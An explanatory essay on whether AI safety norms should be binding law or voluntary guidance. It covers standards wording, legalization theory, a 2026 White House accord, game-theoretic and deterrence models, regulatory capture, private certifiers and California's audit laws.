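# Binding rules or voluntary guidance for AI safety, and who decides the norms

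## What makes an AI safety rule binding or voluntary

AI safety policy consists of the laws, standards, company policies and public promises meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It covers, for example, how developers test a model before release, how they protect it from theft and when they hold it back. Some of these norms are binding obligations under a law or contract, and a breach can bring a fine, a lawsuit or a court order. Others are voluntary commitments, public promises that a company may break or withdraw without legal penalty for the breach itself. Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

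People disagree about whether governments should compel AI companies or advise them. They also disagree about who should write the norms, since companies, funders and governments all stand to gain from how they are written.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on the safety of frontier models. The accord is voluntary, but Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Understanding that phrase requires distinctions that engineers and lawyers drew well before anyone built a large AI model.

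### Must, shall, should and may

Engineers who write technical standards (specifications that a standards body agrees on) give these verbs fixed meanings. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines them for the internet's own specifications. MUST and SHALL both mark an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks an item that an engineer may have valid reasons to ignore in particular circumstances, after carefully weighing the full implications. MAY marks an optional item, which one vendor might include because customers want it and another might leave out. Bradner also asked specification writers to use the strong words sparingly, where systems need them to work together or where they limit behavior that could cause harm.

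The drafting rules of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2021) use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. A firm that departs from a requirement cannot claim to conform to the standard. A recommendation identifies a choice that the drafters think particularly suitable, without ruling out others. Drafters keep "must" for constraints that come from outside the document, such as a law of nature or the need for earthquake-resistant buildings in Japan. A "must" in an ISO standard is therefore not a requirement of that standard, whereas "MUST" is the strongest term in an internet specification. Capitalization can also matter. OASIS, a consortium that publishes software standards, gives its authors an example in which a lower-case "must" only states an aim and an upper-case "MUST"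 sets a condition for conformity.

Bradner's "should" is also stricter than the ISO one. An engineer who ignores Bradner's needs a reason and must have thought through the consequences, while ISO/IEC require neither. If a policy document tells AI developers what they "should" do without defining the word, either meaning is possible.

Even the strongest of these verbs applies only to people who have decided to follow the document. ISO/IEC states that a standard "does not in itself impose any obligation upon anyone to follow it", but a statute or contract that refers to the standard can create that obligation.

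When a statute uses "shall" to impose a duty, the duty applies even to people who never agreed to it. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025) classifies the verbs in the European Union's main law on AI. "Shall" mostly expresses a duty, "shall not" a prohibition, and "may" or "is empowered to" a permission. For instance, providers of high-risk AI systems "shall" have a quality management system. But "shall" can also create a legal fact without commanding anyone, as in the standard clause that a regulation "shall enter into force" on a certain date.

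Lawniczak also identifies clauses that logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise only after someone has failed in an earlier duty. For example, high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements, and a provider with reason to think that its system does not meet them must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Sometimes the follow-up duty falls on somebody else. If an organisation that checks AI systems for conformity stops meeting its own requirements, the authority that appointed it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the appointment. These follow-up duties are perhaps the most practical difference between a statutory duty and a recommendation, because a developer who ignores a recommendation creates no further duty for anyone.

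A court may still treat voluntary guidance as binding. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardization, warned standards committees about content that falls short of a requirement. If a claim arises, judges or contractual partners may conclude that the firm knew of this content and had to observe it.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

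A rule's verb alone is not enough to show how binding the rule is, so it helps to have another way to compare a pledge with a statute. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) provides one for international agreements. It describes any set of rules along three dimensions, each a matter of degree and able to vary independently of the others.

Obligation is the extent to which the law binds actors and exposes them to legal claims, procedures and remedies. The strongest obligations are unconditional duties in language that shows an intent to be bound. Duties that allow withdrawal are weaker. Most arms control treaties, for example, let a country withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Duties merely to try are weaker still, such as the promise by members of the International Monetary Fund to "endeavor" to adopt certain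 economic policies. The lowest level is an explicit statement that no legal obligation is intended, as in the 1992 forest principles, which have "Non-Legally Binding" in their title.

Precision is how narrowly a rule specifies conduct. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is precise, while "Do not drive recklessly" leaves someone to decide afterwards, on the facts, what counted as reckless. ISO/IEC set a demanding standard of precision for their own drafters, who may not use phrases such as "sufficiently strong" in a requirement because no one can verify them objectively. The phrase "robust internal controls", which Rugaber and colleagues quote from the White House accord, would probably not meet that standard.

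A vague rule can be stricter than a precise one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less than usual. Telling them to drive slowly would slow them down more than a speed limit of 55 would.

Delegation is the authority that the parties give to outsiders to interpret the rules, apply them, settle disputes and sometimes make further rules. It ranges from courts with binding powers, through arbitration and mediation, down to bargaining between the parties. Delegation also changes the effect of vague wording. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The phrase is vague, but courts have spent more than a century giving it content, and Abbott and colleagues count the act as hard law. Where no court or agency has that role, the actors whom a vague norm is meant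 to govern usually interpret it themselves. This matters a good deal for AI, where many of the norms are vague and few outsiders have authority over their meaning.

Rules differ in how binding they are, how precise they are and how much authority they delegate, so they fall on a scale with many steps. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on European security, is moderately precise and expressly non-binding. Rules can also move up this scale over time. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer bound its parties mostly to generalities, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added detailed limits.

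The softer part of the scale is usually called soft law, meaning written norms such as principles, codes and declarations that guide conduct without full legal force. Abbott and colleagues use "soft" more broadly, to include binding treaties that are vague or that give outside parties no authority. A rule may be soft by choice rather than through poor drafting, and *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) stresses that governments, firms and activists often prefer soft rules.

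Applying the scheme to AI takes some judgement, because it was designed for treaties and, as Abbott and colleagues concede, none of its dimensions can be fully measured. Four common instruments can still be roughly placed within it. One is the safety framework, a developer's own published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of danger. Another is the EU's code of practice, a detailed document that companies may sign to show how they meet a more general legal duty.

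| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (2026) | None in law | Low: names areas of risk, sets no tests or thresholds | Low: outside auditors, with no rules on their powers or independence |
| A company's safety framework | None in law unless a statute or contract adds it; the company can rewrite the text | Varies: high where the company names tests and thresholds, low elsewhere | Low: the company interprets its own text |
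| EU code of practice | Signing is optional; the legal duty behind the code is not | Fairly high compared with the duty it explains | High for the underlying duty, which regulators and courts apply |
| State statute on frontier AI | High for the developers it covers | Mixed: a filing deadline is precise, a duty to act "reasonably" is not | High: state officials can bring cases and courts decide them |

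The code of practice is the hardest to classify as binding or voluntary. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that declines can still be bound by the duty the code explains.

The table also shows only each text's default status, because a text can become more binding without any change in its wording. The World Bank's policies on environmental assessment become legally binding once a loan agreement incorporates them. A legislature that ordered AI developers to follow their own published frameworks would make those frameworks binding in much the same way.

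### What "morally binding" can mean

Discussions of AI rules tend to conflate a rule's wording, legal force, enforcement and moral force. The White House accord is a useful example because the four are so clearly separate in it.

Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reported that under the accord companies "should" implement four layers of controls. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reported that the same one-page text "mandates" the four layers and that companies "must" empower an internal team. Someone who read only the second article could easily think that Washington had imposed a rule.

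An analysis in the National Law Review found no federal regulatory requirement, penalty, supervising agency or certification scheme in the accord. Replacing every "should" with "shall" would not have added any of these. Abbott and colleagues similarly point out that a non-binding declaration can have exactly the same content as a treaty or statute and still be a very different instrument.

Enforcement means detecting breaches and attaching consequences to them, and legal force does not guarantee it. A legislature can pass a binding law that no agency ever applies, while a company that breaks a voluntary promise may still lose customers or anger investors. Trump told reporters that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", so somebody may end up looking for breaches of the accord without any legal power to punish them. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left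 compliance out of their definition of legalization. If "binding" meant "obeyed", no one could investigate whether binding rules are obeyed more than voluntary ones, which is the question most worth answering for AI safety.

Trump's phrase "morally binding" still implies moral force. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explains it as a public commitment backed by political and reputational pressure. That seems right as a prediction of how the accord might work, but reputation differs from morality, since a company can have a moral reason to keep a promise even when nobody is watching.

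A merely moral obligation still has some force. Abbott and colleagues note that governments cannot bring legal claims against each other under a non-binding agreement, but they can make normative claims and use political remedies. Critics of the six companies can do the same. According to the text that Republic World quotes, the signers committed themselves to the controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies", and anyone can later cite that sentence against them.

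A promise binds morally only as far as its content is clear, and the companies supply most of the accord's content. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Nobody has the authority to rule that a signer has broken its word. The most important moral duties in this area probably depend little on the accord. A developer whose model could help someone make a chemical weapon has strong reasons to prevent that, whether or not its chief executive signed the accord.

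### Who can set the norms

Weatherall's objection is about who writes the rules, and many parties can claim a part in that. Legislatures decide whom a law covers, what it requires of them, what the penalties are for a breach and which body decides. Regulators interpret the terms that legislators left vague, so a vaguer statute lets them determine more of its content. They also choose which cases to pursue.

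Standards bodies control technical details such as test methods and definitions. ISO and IEC define a standard as a document established by consensus and approved by a recognized body, so the people who take part in reaching that consensus influence the standard. Companies write their own safety frameworks and, where no law intervenes, decide when to release a model. They also hold most of the information others would need to judge that decision.

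External evaluators test a developer's models or audit its safety controls. They influence what gets measured and what counts as a pass, within the access the developer allows. Philanthropies, governments and AI companies have less visible control through the safety research they fund, because a regulator can hardly require a test that nobody has paid to develop.

These roles overlap in practice. In early August 2026 the US government met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported the complaint from firms outside that group. Eastland describes the Trump administration as suspicious of the best-suited evaluation groups because of their ideological leanings. Under the September accord, the signing companies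 agreed to meet regularly to draw up safety standards and best practices for their industry, which a standards body or a regulator might otherwise do.

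## The arguments for obligation and for voluntary guidance

Supporters of binding rules argue mostly from incentives, and supporters of voluntary guidance mostly from knowledge. Both can be right, because a company may know better than any regulator how to make its model safe and still have good commercial reasons not to do it.

### Competition and good intentions

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued in an essay for the *Economist* that nobody should trust AI companies to govern themselves, and that governments must regulate them as they regulate other industries. They drew on their experience on OpenAI's board, which they left after it reversed its November 2023 decision to replace the chief executive, Sam Altman. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* discussed their argument in 2024, just after 16 technology companies had agreed to safety commitments at a summit in Seoul.

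The argument has two premises. Profit motives push companies to weaken their safety practices, even when their leaders have good intentions, and a company that breaks a voluntary commitment suffers no serious consequences. If both are true, companies will break their promises once keeping them becomes expensive, and only a legal duty will bind them. Soon after Altman's firing, Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) had similarly concluded in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* that a society that wants to slow the rollout of AI will need top-down government regulation.

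Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who sat on OpenAI's next board, rejected Toner and McCauley's account of events at the company. The argument could still hold, since it applies to any company with competitors. Its second premise is easier to dispute. In a comment on the Center for AI Safety newsletter, a reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries listed what a company risks by abandoning one. The company looks hypocritical to its staff, the public and regulators. If it used its safety practices to sell a product, it may face claims of deceptive advertising, and if it is publicly traded, shareholders may sue it for misleading them. Large organizations also find it hard to dismantle teams and procedures they have set up.

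So breaking a promise does cost something. The question is whether it costs more than the company gains, and a simple model helps here.

### The race as a two-firm game

Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would gain if neither defected. A company that ignores safety can move faster, spend less and take market share from careful rivals. Wildeford compares the remedy to labor laws, which prevent a race to the bottom on worker protections.

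An example with invented numbers shows what a law would change. Two firms each choose to be careful or careless. If both are careful, each earns 3. If both are careless, each earns 1, because accidents and lost trust reduce their profits. If only one is careless, it earns 4 and the careful firm earns 0. The table gives one firm's earnings in this race, in the same race with a penalty of 2 for carelessness, and in a market where a firm earns less from being careless when its rival is careful.

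| The firm | Its rival | Plain race | Race with a penalty of 2 | Market that rewards care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Careless | Careful | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Careful | Careless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careless | Careless | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the plain race, a careless firm earns 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a careless one. Both firms are therefore careless and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by being careful. Promises to be careful do not help, because a firm that fully believes its rival's promise still earns more by being careless.

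With the penalty, a firm earns more by being careful than by being careless, by 3 to 2 if its rival is careful and by 0 to −1 if its rival is careless, so each firm chooses care without having to trust the other. Any penalty above 1 would be enough. Both firms also earn more than before, since each earns 3 and neither pays the penalty. A company can therefore be sincere in asking for a law that threatens it with fines.

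In the last column, customers and investors leave a careless firm when a careful one is available, so cheating earns only 2. Mutual care is now the best outcome for each firm, so if the firms trust each other's promises, neither has a reason to cheat and no law is needed. But a firm that expects its rival to be careless should be careless too, since that earns 1 instead of 0. With these numbers, being careful is the better choice once a firm thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful.

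A promise to be careful isn't enough to create that trust. Even a firm that plans to be careless prefers a careful rival, because it then earns 2 instead of 1, so it would make the same promise as an honest firm. Rivals can learn something from the promise only if somebody can check it. Competitors may struggle to check each other directly. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that sharing safety information among themselves could breach antitrust law, so they need an intermediary.

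Promises can hold even in the plain race if it is repeated. Suppose the firms meet in round after round, and each will be careless forever once it has seen the other cheat. A firm that cheats gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later round, so it does better to keep its promise as long as the chance of another round is above one in three. Firms that expect to compete for years easily meet this condition, but a firm that thinks the winner of the current round will keep the lead for good does not.

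The companies are probably in different games for different risks, though this is an empirical question. Customers notice when a chatbot leaks their data, but they cannot easily see how well a developer protects its model from theft, and most people harmed by a stolen model would not be the developer's customers. The game-theoretic model also leaves out the public. Two firms could keep every promise to each other and still agree on less care than everyone else would want.

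### When a fine deters

The penalty in the game was certain, while real regulators miss breaches. A firm that cares only about money will comply when the probability of detection multiplied by the fine exceeds its gain from the breach:

p × F > G

In the plain race, the gain from a breach is 1, so a fine of 2 deters breaches only if the regulator catches more than half of them.

The EU's AI Act caps fines on large providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would therefore face a fine of at most €600 million. Suppose that skipping a required round of tests would let it launch two months early and make an extra €150 million. If the regulator always imposes the maximum fine, it must catch more than one in four such breaches for the expected fine to exceed that gain. If it catches only one in five, the expected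 fine is €120 million and skipping the tests pays. If the early launch were worth €700 million, skipping the tests would pay even if the regulator caught every breach.

The maximum fine of three percent of annual turnover is about eleven days of revenue. If a head start over rivals is worth more than that, the fine has to be backed by another penalty, such as an order to withdraw the model. Better detection can also help by making a fine more likely, but it cannot raise the expected fine above the maximum. The Center for AI Safety suggests legal duties for chip designers, chip manufacturers and cloud providers. Training a frontier model requires large amounts of computing power, so these companies could show governments who is building what.

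The same condition applies to promises, except that the penalty is lost customers and trust instead of a fine. An unenforced statute, with p near zero, may therefore deter less than a closely watched promise. Many managers obey the law simply because it is the law, and the formula applies only to firms whose managers would not.

### Why principles work better in medicine

Another argument for obligation is that voluntary principles alone are unlikely to guide AI developers. By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and reviewers noticed that many of these resembled the classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that the resemblance is misleading, because principles guide doctors with the help of four supports that AI development lacks.

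One support is that doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and owe patients fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to put another person's interests first. Companies that build AI owe such duties mainly to their shareholders. A second support is medicine's long history as a profession that revised its norms after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed the Nazi experiments on human beings. A third is a set of tested ways to turn principles into practice, including ethics committees, licensing and precedents. Doctors rarely reason directly from a high-level principle when treating a patient. Finally, a negligent doctor can face a malpractice suit or lose the license to practice, while the main professional bodies in computing can at most expel a member, who can then keep working.

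Mittelstadt argues that without these supports, a principle such as fairness settles very little. People with sincere but conflicting views of what is fair can all sign the same statement because it leaves their conflict unresolved, and the developer then chooses how to interpret it.

He also cites research on whether codes of ethics change behavior. One study found that the Association for Computing Machinery's code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of professional codes found that merely having a code had no discernible effect. Codes made a difference only where organizations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. Most of this evidence comes from outside AI, and it concerns individual professionals rather than companies.

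The argument also applies more strongly to some promises than to others. A pledge to respect human dignity is very vague, whereas a safety framework that names a test and a threshold already includes some of the translation into practice that Mittelstadt found missing. The framework still lacks his fourth support, a sanction from outside. Legal force does not supply the other three, since a statute that required AI to be "fair" would leave a judge to settle the same disagreement. Mittelstadt asks for more than legislation, including licenses for developers of high-risk systems, independent audits and detailed case studies inside companies.

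### What regulators do not know

The best-known argument for voluntary guidance is that good rules require detailed knowledge of the technology, which companies have and officials mostly lack. The technology changes before officials can catch up, and a mistaken law is hard to repeal. On this view, it is therefore better to let companies work out good practice first.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, takes the first premise from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that lawmakers cannot gather the scattered, local and changing knowledge that finely tuned rules would need. The rest of his argument relies on what lawyers call ossification. Changing a regulation involves so much procedure and legal risk that agencies stop trying, and the old rule stays in force while the technology changes. Agencies then turn to guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are less transparent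 and harder for voters to control, so an attempt at hard law can end up as soft law written by officials.

Ball points to several AI laws and bills that defined the models they covered by technical thresholds. Developers then began to make "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main training run. Many of the thresholds would have missed these models, although they were plainly at the frontier. Wildeford cites an older case, the US National Environmental Policy Act. Full reviews under the act have sometimes taken more than four or five years, and they have delayed the clean energy projects that an environmental law ought to help.

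In *Why companies should be leading on AI governance*, Jade Leung argues that states are ill-equipped to govern AI. She is answering the usual reasons for looking to states rather than companies, which are that states have legitimate political authority, that only they can pass laws, and that they exist to provide public goods that nobody else will.

This difficulty is real, but it is only a limited argument for voluntary guidance, because officials who know too little to write a detailed rule may still know enough to impose a general duty. Dickinson himself wants courts to apply the general law of fraud, contract and compensation for harm, which is binding rather than voluntary. Existing law can apply to new technology. Wildeford recounts that the Federal Communications Commission fined a political consultant $6 million under a 1991 statute on robocalls after he used a cloned voice of President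 Biden to discourage voters in New Hampshire.

Ball doubts that such after-the-fact enforcement is enough. If criminals used an AI agent to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the police would have to investigate each one, while the developer whose model made them possible might have had little or no duty to prevent them. To avoid outdated thresholds, he proposes regulating the company instead of the model, since companies change more slowly.

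The other common worry is that by slowing careful firms at home, a national law may only help careless ones abroad. This could happen in the plain race, where both firms are careless and earn 1 without a law. If the penalty applies only to the home firm, that firm becomes careful and its payoff falls to 0, while its foreign rival stays careless and its payoff rises to 4.

A law can address foreign competition by covering every firm that sells in a market, wherever it is based, as the EU's AI Act does. Foreign competition weakens voluntary promises too. Wildeford notes that Google cited competition and a complex geopolitical landscape when it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Foreign competition remains a serious worry when rivals do not need the regulated market, such as a developer that works mainly for its own government.

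### Principles or specific rules

The knowledge argument often conflates obligation and precision, two of the dimensions that Abbott and his co-authors separated. A legislature can make a vague duty binding. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its proposal for frontier AI on this possibility.

Regulators can set a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", or a rule, such as a requirement that developers test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to meet the wording of a requirement rather than its purpose. Principles adapt better and suit cases where the regulator does not know which conduct would best serve its goal, but they are more expensive to enforce and leave companies less sure of what they must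 do.

Schuett and colleagues place the options on a spectrum and argue that policymakers should choose a point on it separately for each requirement. They ask how specific each requirement should be allowed to become and who should add the detail, which can come from legislation, regulation or voluntary standards. They apply these questions to nine safety practices, including evaluating models, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reporting vulnerabilities. Overall, they recommend starting with mandatory principles and a few specific rules, with regulators and third parties closely overseeing how developers comply. Meanwhile, they say, governments should urgently build up their own expertise, and the regime should probably become more rule-based over time.

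The recommendation depends on seven assumptions, which the paper states openly:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still immature.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
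- Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

If these fail, Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better.

The sixth assumption seems the most doubtful. A regulator that cannot say where a danger threshold should lie may also struggle to judge whether a company has set its own too high, even though finding a flaw in a safety case is often easier than writing a rule for every case in advance. The regulator would then tend to defer to the company, and the mandatory principle would work much like self-regulation. The call for expertise is therefore central to the proposal. The last assumption is plausible for a handful of very rich developers but much less so for small ones.

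### From promise to custom to law

Wildeford defends voluntary commitments as an early stage of regulation, using aviation as his model. Airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards through their industry associations, and federal rules later built on these practices and standards. In AI, the sequence starts with a company's own policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Governments and companies then agree on broad goals, as they did at the White House and in Seoul. Companies learn which practices work, and these become industry best practice. If some companies do not follow it, or it proves inadequate, legislators can write it into law, by then with evidence that the rule is workable.

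Voluntary promises can acquire legal force before any legislature acts. A person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. To decide what care was reasonable, courts often look at what similar companies do. A safety practice can become the standard if it addresses a recognized risk, experts generally approve of it and it is common in the industry, even if some companies have not adopted it. If competitors keep their promises to follow such a practice, a developer that never made that promise could lose a lawsuit for not following it.

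Wildeford takes the legal side of this argument from a paper by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung on tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. They write that a developer might already be liable if it carelessly builds a system that creates a destructive computer worm, if its system pursues a goal in a harmful way, or if it fails to take reasonable precautions against malicious users.

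The mechanism can also weaken safety norms, because a company that expects courts to hold it to common practice has a reason to keep that practice modest or to describe its own safety measures vaguely. Negligence law also works only when a victim can sue and a defendant can pay, so it offers little protection against a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

Wildeford acknowledges two limits to the pathway. First, it relies on learning from failure. A dam collapse in Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people in 1911 and led to the state's first dam safety law, but a sufficiently bad AI accident might leave no second chance. Second, it takes time. Aviation had decades to turn custom into law, while AI systems regularly go from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task within two or three years. He concludes that voluntary commitments are a good place to start and that governments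 may have to step in earlier than they normally would, at the risk of writing worse rules.

### Regulation that serves the regulated

Public-choice economists, who study officials, politicians and lobbyists as people with interests of their own, object that binding rules tend to end up serving the industry they were meant to restrain. In a classic 1971 statement that Dickinson quotes, George Stigler wrote that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". These economists reason that a favorable rule brings large gains to a few companies and small losses to everyone else, so the companies organize and the public does not. Regulators also depend on the companies for technical knowledge. Dickinson expects AI rules to entrench the largest firms as a result.

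According to Longterm Wiki's summary, a 2025 paper by Metcalf in *AI & Society* argues that safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to powerful incumbents, who can exploit safety rules for economic or political advantage. R Street, a think tank, applies the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to such rules. The theory is named after two groups that gained from bans on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists wanted the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers wanted them because they brought in customers. Sincere safety advocates could likewise supply the moral case for rules that mostly benefit large developers.

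Ball accepts the general point but worries more about other industries. He thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. But doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies all stand to lose from advanced AI, and a central regulator would give them a single place to lobby for restrictions. They might ask it, for example, to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work.

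The objection does not count against obligation, because voluntary norms are plainly easier to influence than binding rules. A company that writes its own safety framework doesn't have to lobby anyone. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* calls this a fundamental conflict of interest, since the company regulates itself. Fathom has its own position to defend, as a nonprofit that promotes private oversight of AI under government supervision, but the point is hard to dispute. Industry influence can also result in too little law. The experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* were mainly concerned about capture that leaves regulation absent, weak or lopsided.

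The objection about regulatory capture still has some force, because a law that a company shapes to serve itself also binds its competitors, whereas a self-serving promise binds only the company that makes it. Capture is therefore a stronger argument against rules that are expensive for small firms, such as a license for every developer, than against duties that fall only on the few largest firms.

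### Competing private regulators

Ball, who was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper, proposes a compromise between binding rules and voluntary guidance. A statute would let the government authorize several private bodies to oversee frontier developers. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would verify that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In exchange, the developer would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse its models. The private bodies would compete with each other on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance, and the government would supervise them.

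His case rests on what he sees as the weaknesses of a single public regulator. He observes that people usually dislike monopolies but assume that regulation has to be one. Agencies are slow to adopt new technology, but anyone who oversees AI will need to use it. Congress may also fail to fund the work. The bureau that enforces American export controls on AI chips has had support from both parties but still lacks money and modern computer systems. Companies might also share sensitive data more willingly with a neutral private body than with an agency that could use it against them.

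AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that, under most proposals of this kind, developers would select and pay the organizations that certify them, so a strict certifier could lose business to a lenient one. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, because insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but the competition he wants between private regulators also creates the danger of one.

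Making certified developers immune from suits over misuse would also conflict somewhat with Wildeford's argument, because courts would have fewer occasions to turn industry practice into a standard of care. The private bodies would have to set that standard instead, and the public would have to trust them to set it high enough.

California has adopted a cautious version. SB 813, a bill that Fathom backed, would at one stage have shielded certified developers from tort liability. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 gives them less protection. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, no company has to get an audit, and in a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts will have to decide what that means. A companion law, AB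 1405, bars auditors from conducting audits where a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told reporters that the state could not let industry "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

### Promises under the threat of law

Many defenders of voluntary commitments do not expect them to work on their own. Wildeford argues that companies keep promises partly because they know backsliding could provoke public outrage and then legislation. He adds that this works only if governments and the public are paying attention.

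The threat of legislation is weakened because a new law would burden every company, while the gain from breaking a promise goes to one. Suppose a breach earns a firm 1, a new law would cost each of five firms 3, and the breach makes the law 20 percentage points more likely. The firm's expected cost is only 0.6, so it breaks its promise, even though the expected cost to all five firms together is 3. The threat also depends on legislators who would act after a breach and hold back otherwise. If companies think a law will come anyway, or never will, the threat gives them no reason to keep their promises.

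Critics argue the opposite, that voluntary commitments delay regulation. Mittelstadt writes that declarations of principle give policymakers a reason not to pursue new regulation, and Fathom warns that self-regulation can reduce political support for new rules. A reader of Wildeford's article suggested that voluntary commitments could even do harm by giving people a false sense of safety.

These claims are compatible. A company may make a promise to prevent a law, then keep it because breaking it could lead to one. It matters more whether legislators treat the promise as a first draft of a statute or as a substitute for one. California treated it as something like a draft. The companies in Seoul agreed in 2024 to set thresholds for severe risks, and a year later the state's SB 53 required certain developers to publish their safety frameworks. This one law shows that promises need not prevent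 legislation, but it cannot show that they speed it up, since California might have acted just as soon without them.

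## How AI safety documents word their demands

A legislature has to reword a promise when turning it into a statute. Several researchers have studied such wording choices by comparing the topics and language of AI documents. Their work shows fairly clearly that companies, governments and nonprofits write about different topics, but it offers much less evidence on whether some of them make stronger demands than others.

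### What different authors write about

*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) is the most careful comparison of documents from different sectors, but the documents all predate ChatGPT. They are ethics codes, principles, guidelines and policy strategies from January 2016 to July 2019. Schiff and colleagues collected 224 candidates and kept 112 that were available in English and dealt with both AI and ethics. They counted professional associations and universities as non-governmental organizations (NGOs).

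The researchers drew up a list of 25 topics, from privacy to unemployment. Two researchers read each document separately and scored each topic 0 if it was absent, 1 if the document mentioned it in passing and 2 if the document developed it. They then spent more than 40 hours settling their disagreements. A single clear sentence in a one-page code could earn a 2, so that documents would not lose points for being short.

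| Author | Documents | Average number of topics | Average score per topic | Share going beyond a passing mention of law | Average pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and intergovernmental bodies | 54 | 16.6 | 1.02 | More than half | 39 |
| NGOs | 32 | 15.5 | 1.02 | One in three | 46 |
| Companies | 26 | 12 | 0.76 | One in five | 14 |

Companies covered fewer topics than the other two groups but treated those topics about as fully. Their average in the score column is low because it includes a zero for every topic they left out. When Schiff and colleagues counted only the topics that a document mentioned, all three groups scored between about 1.5 and 1.63. The companies' documents were also much shorter, which the researchers accept could explain some of the differences.

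Length less easily explains which topics each group preferred. Companies gave relatively high priority to bias, transparency and consent, several of which they could present as problems with a technical fix. Governments wrote more about economic growth and unemployment, while NGOs wrote more than companies did about accountability, misuse and misinformation. Schiff and colleagues suggest that each group wrote about what it felt responsible for, which for companies was mostly their customers and shareholders. They also suspect that companies were partly signaling, since they gave social responsibility and trust relatively high priority but engaged little with law. They are almost as critical of governments, whose documents often treated ethics as secondary to economic competition.

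One organization or a small committee wrote about three-quarters of the company documents in a closed process. About half of the public-sector documents drew on many organizations or people, for instance through workshops or public comment. Documents with less participation tended to cover fewer topics, but this simple correlation does not show that consulting more people would have added any. The researchers also had to rely on each document's own account of how it was written.

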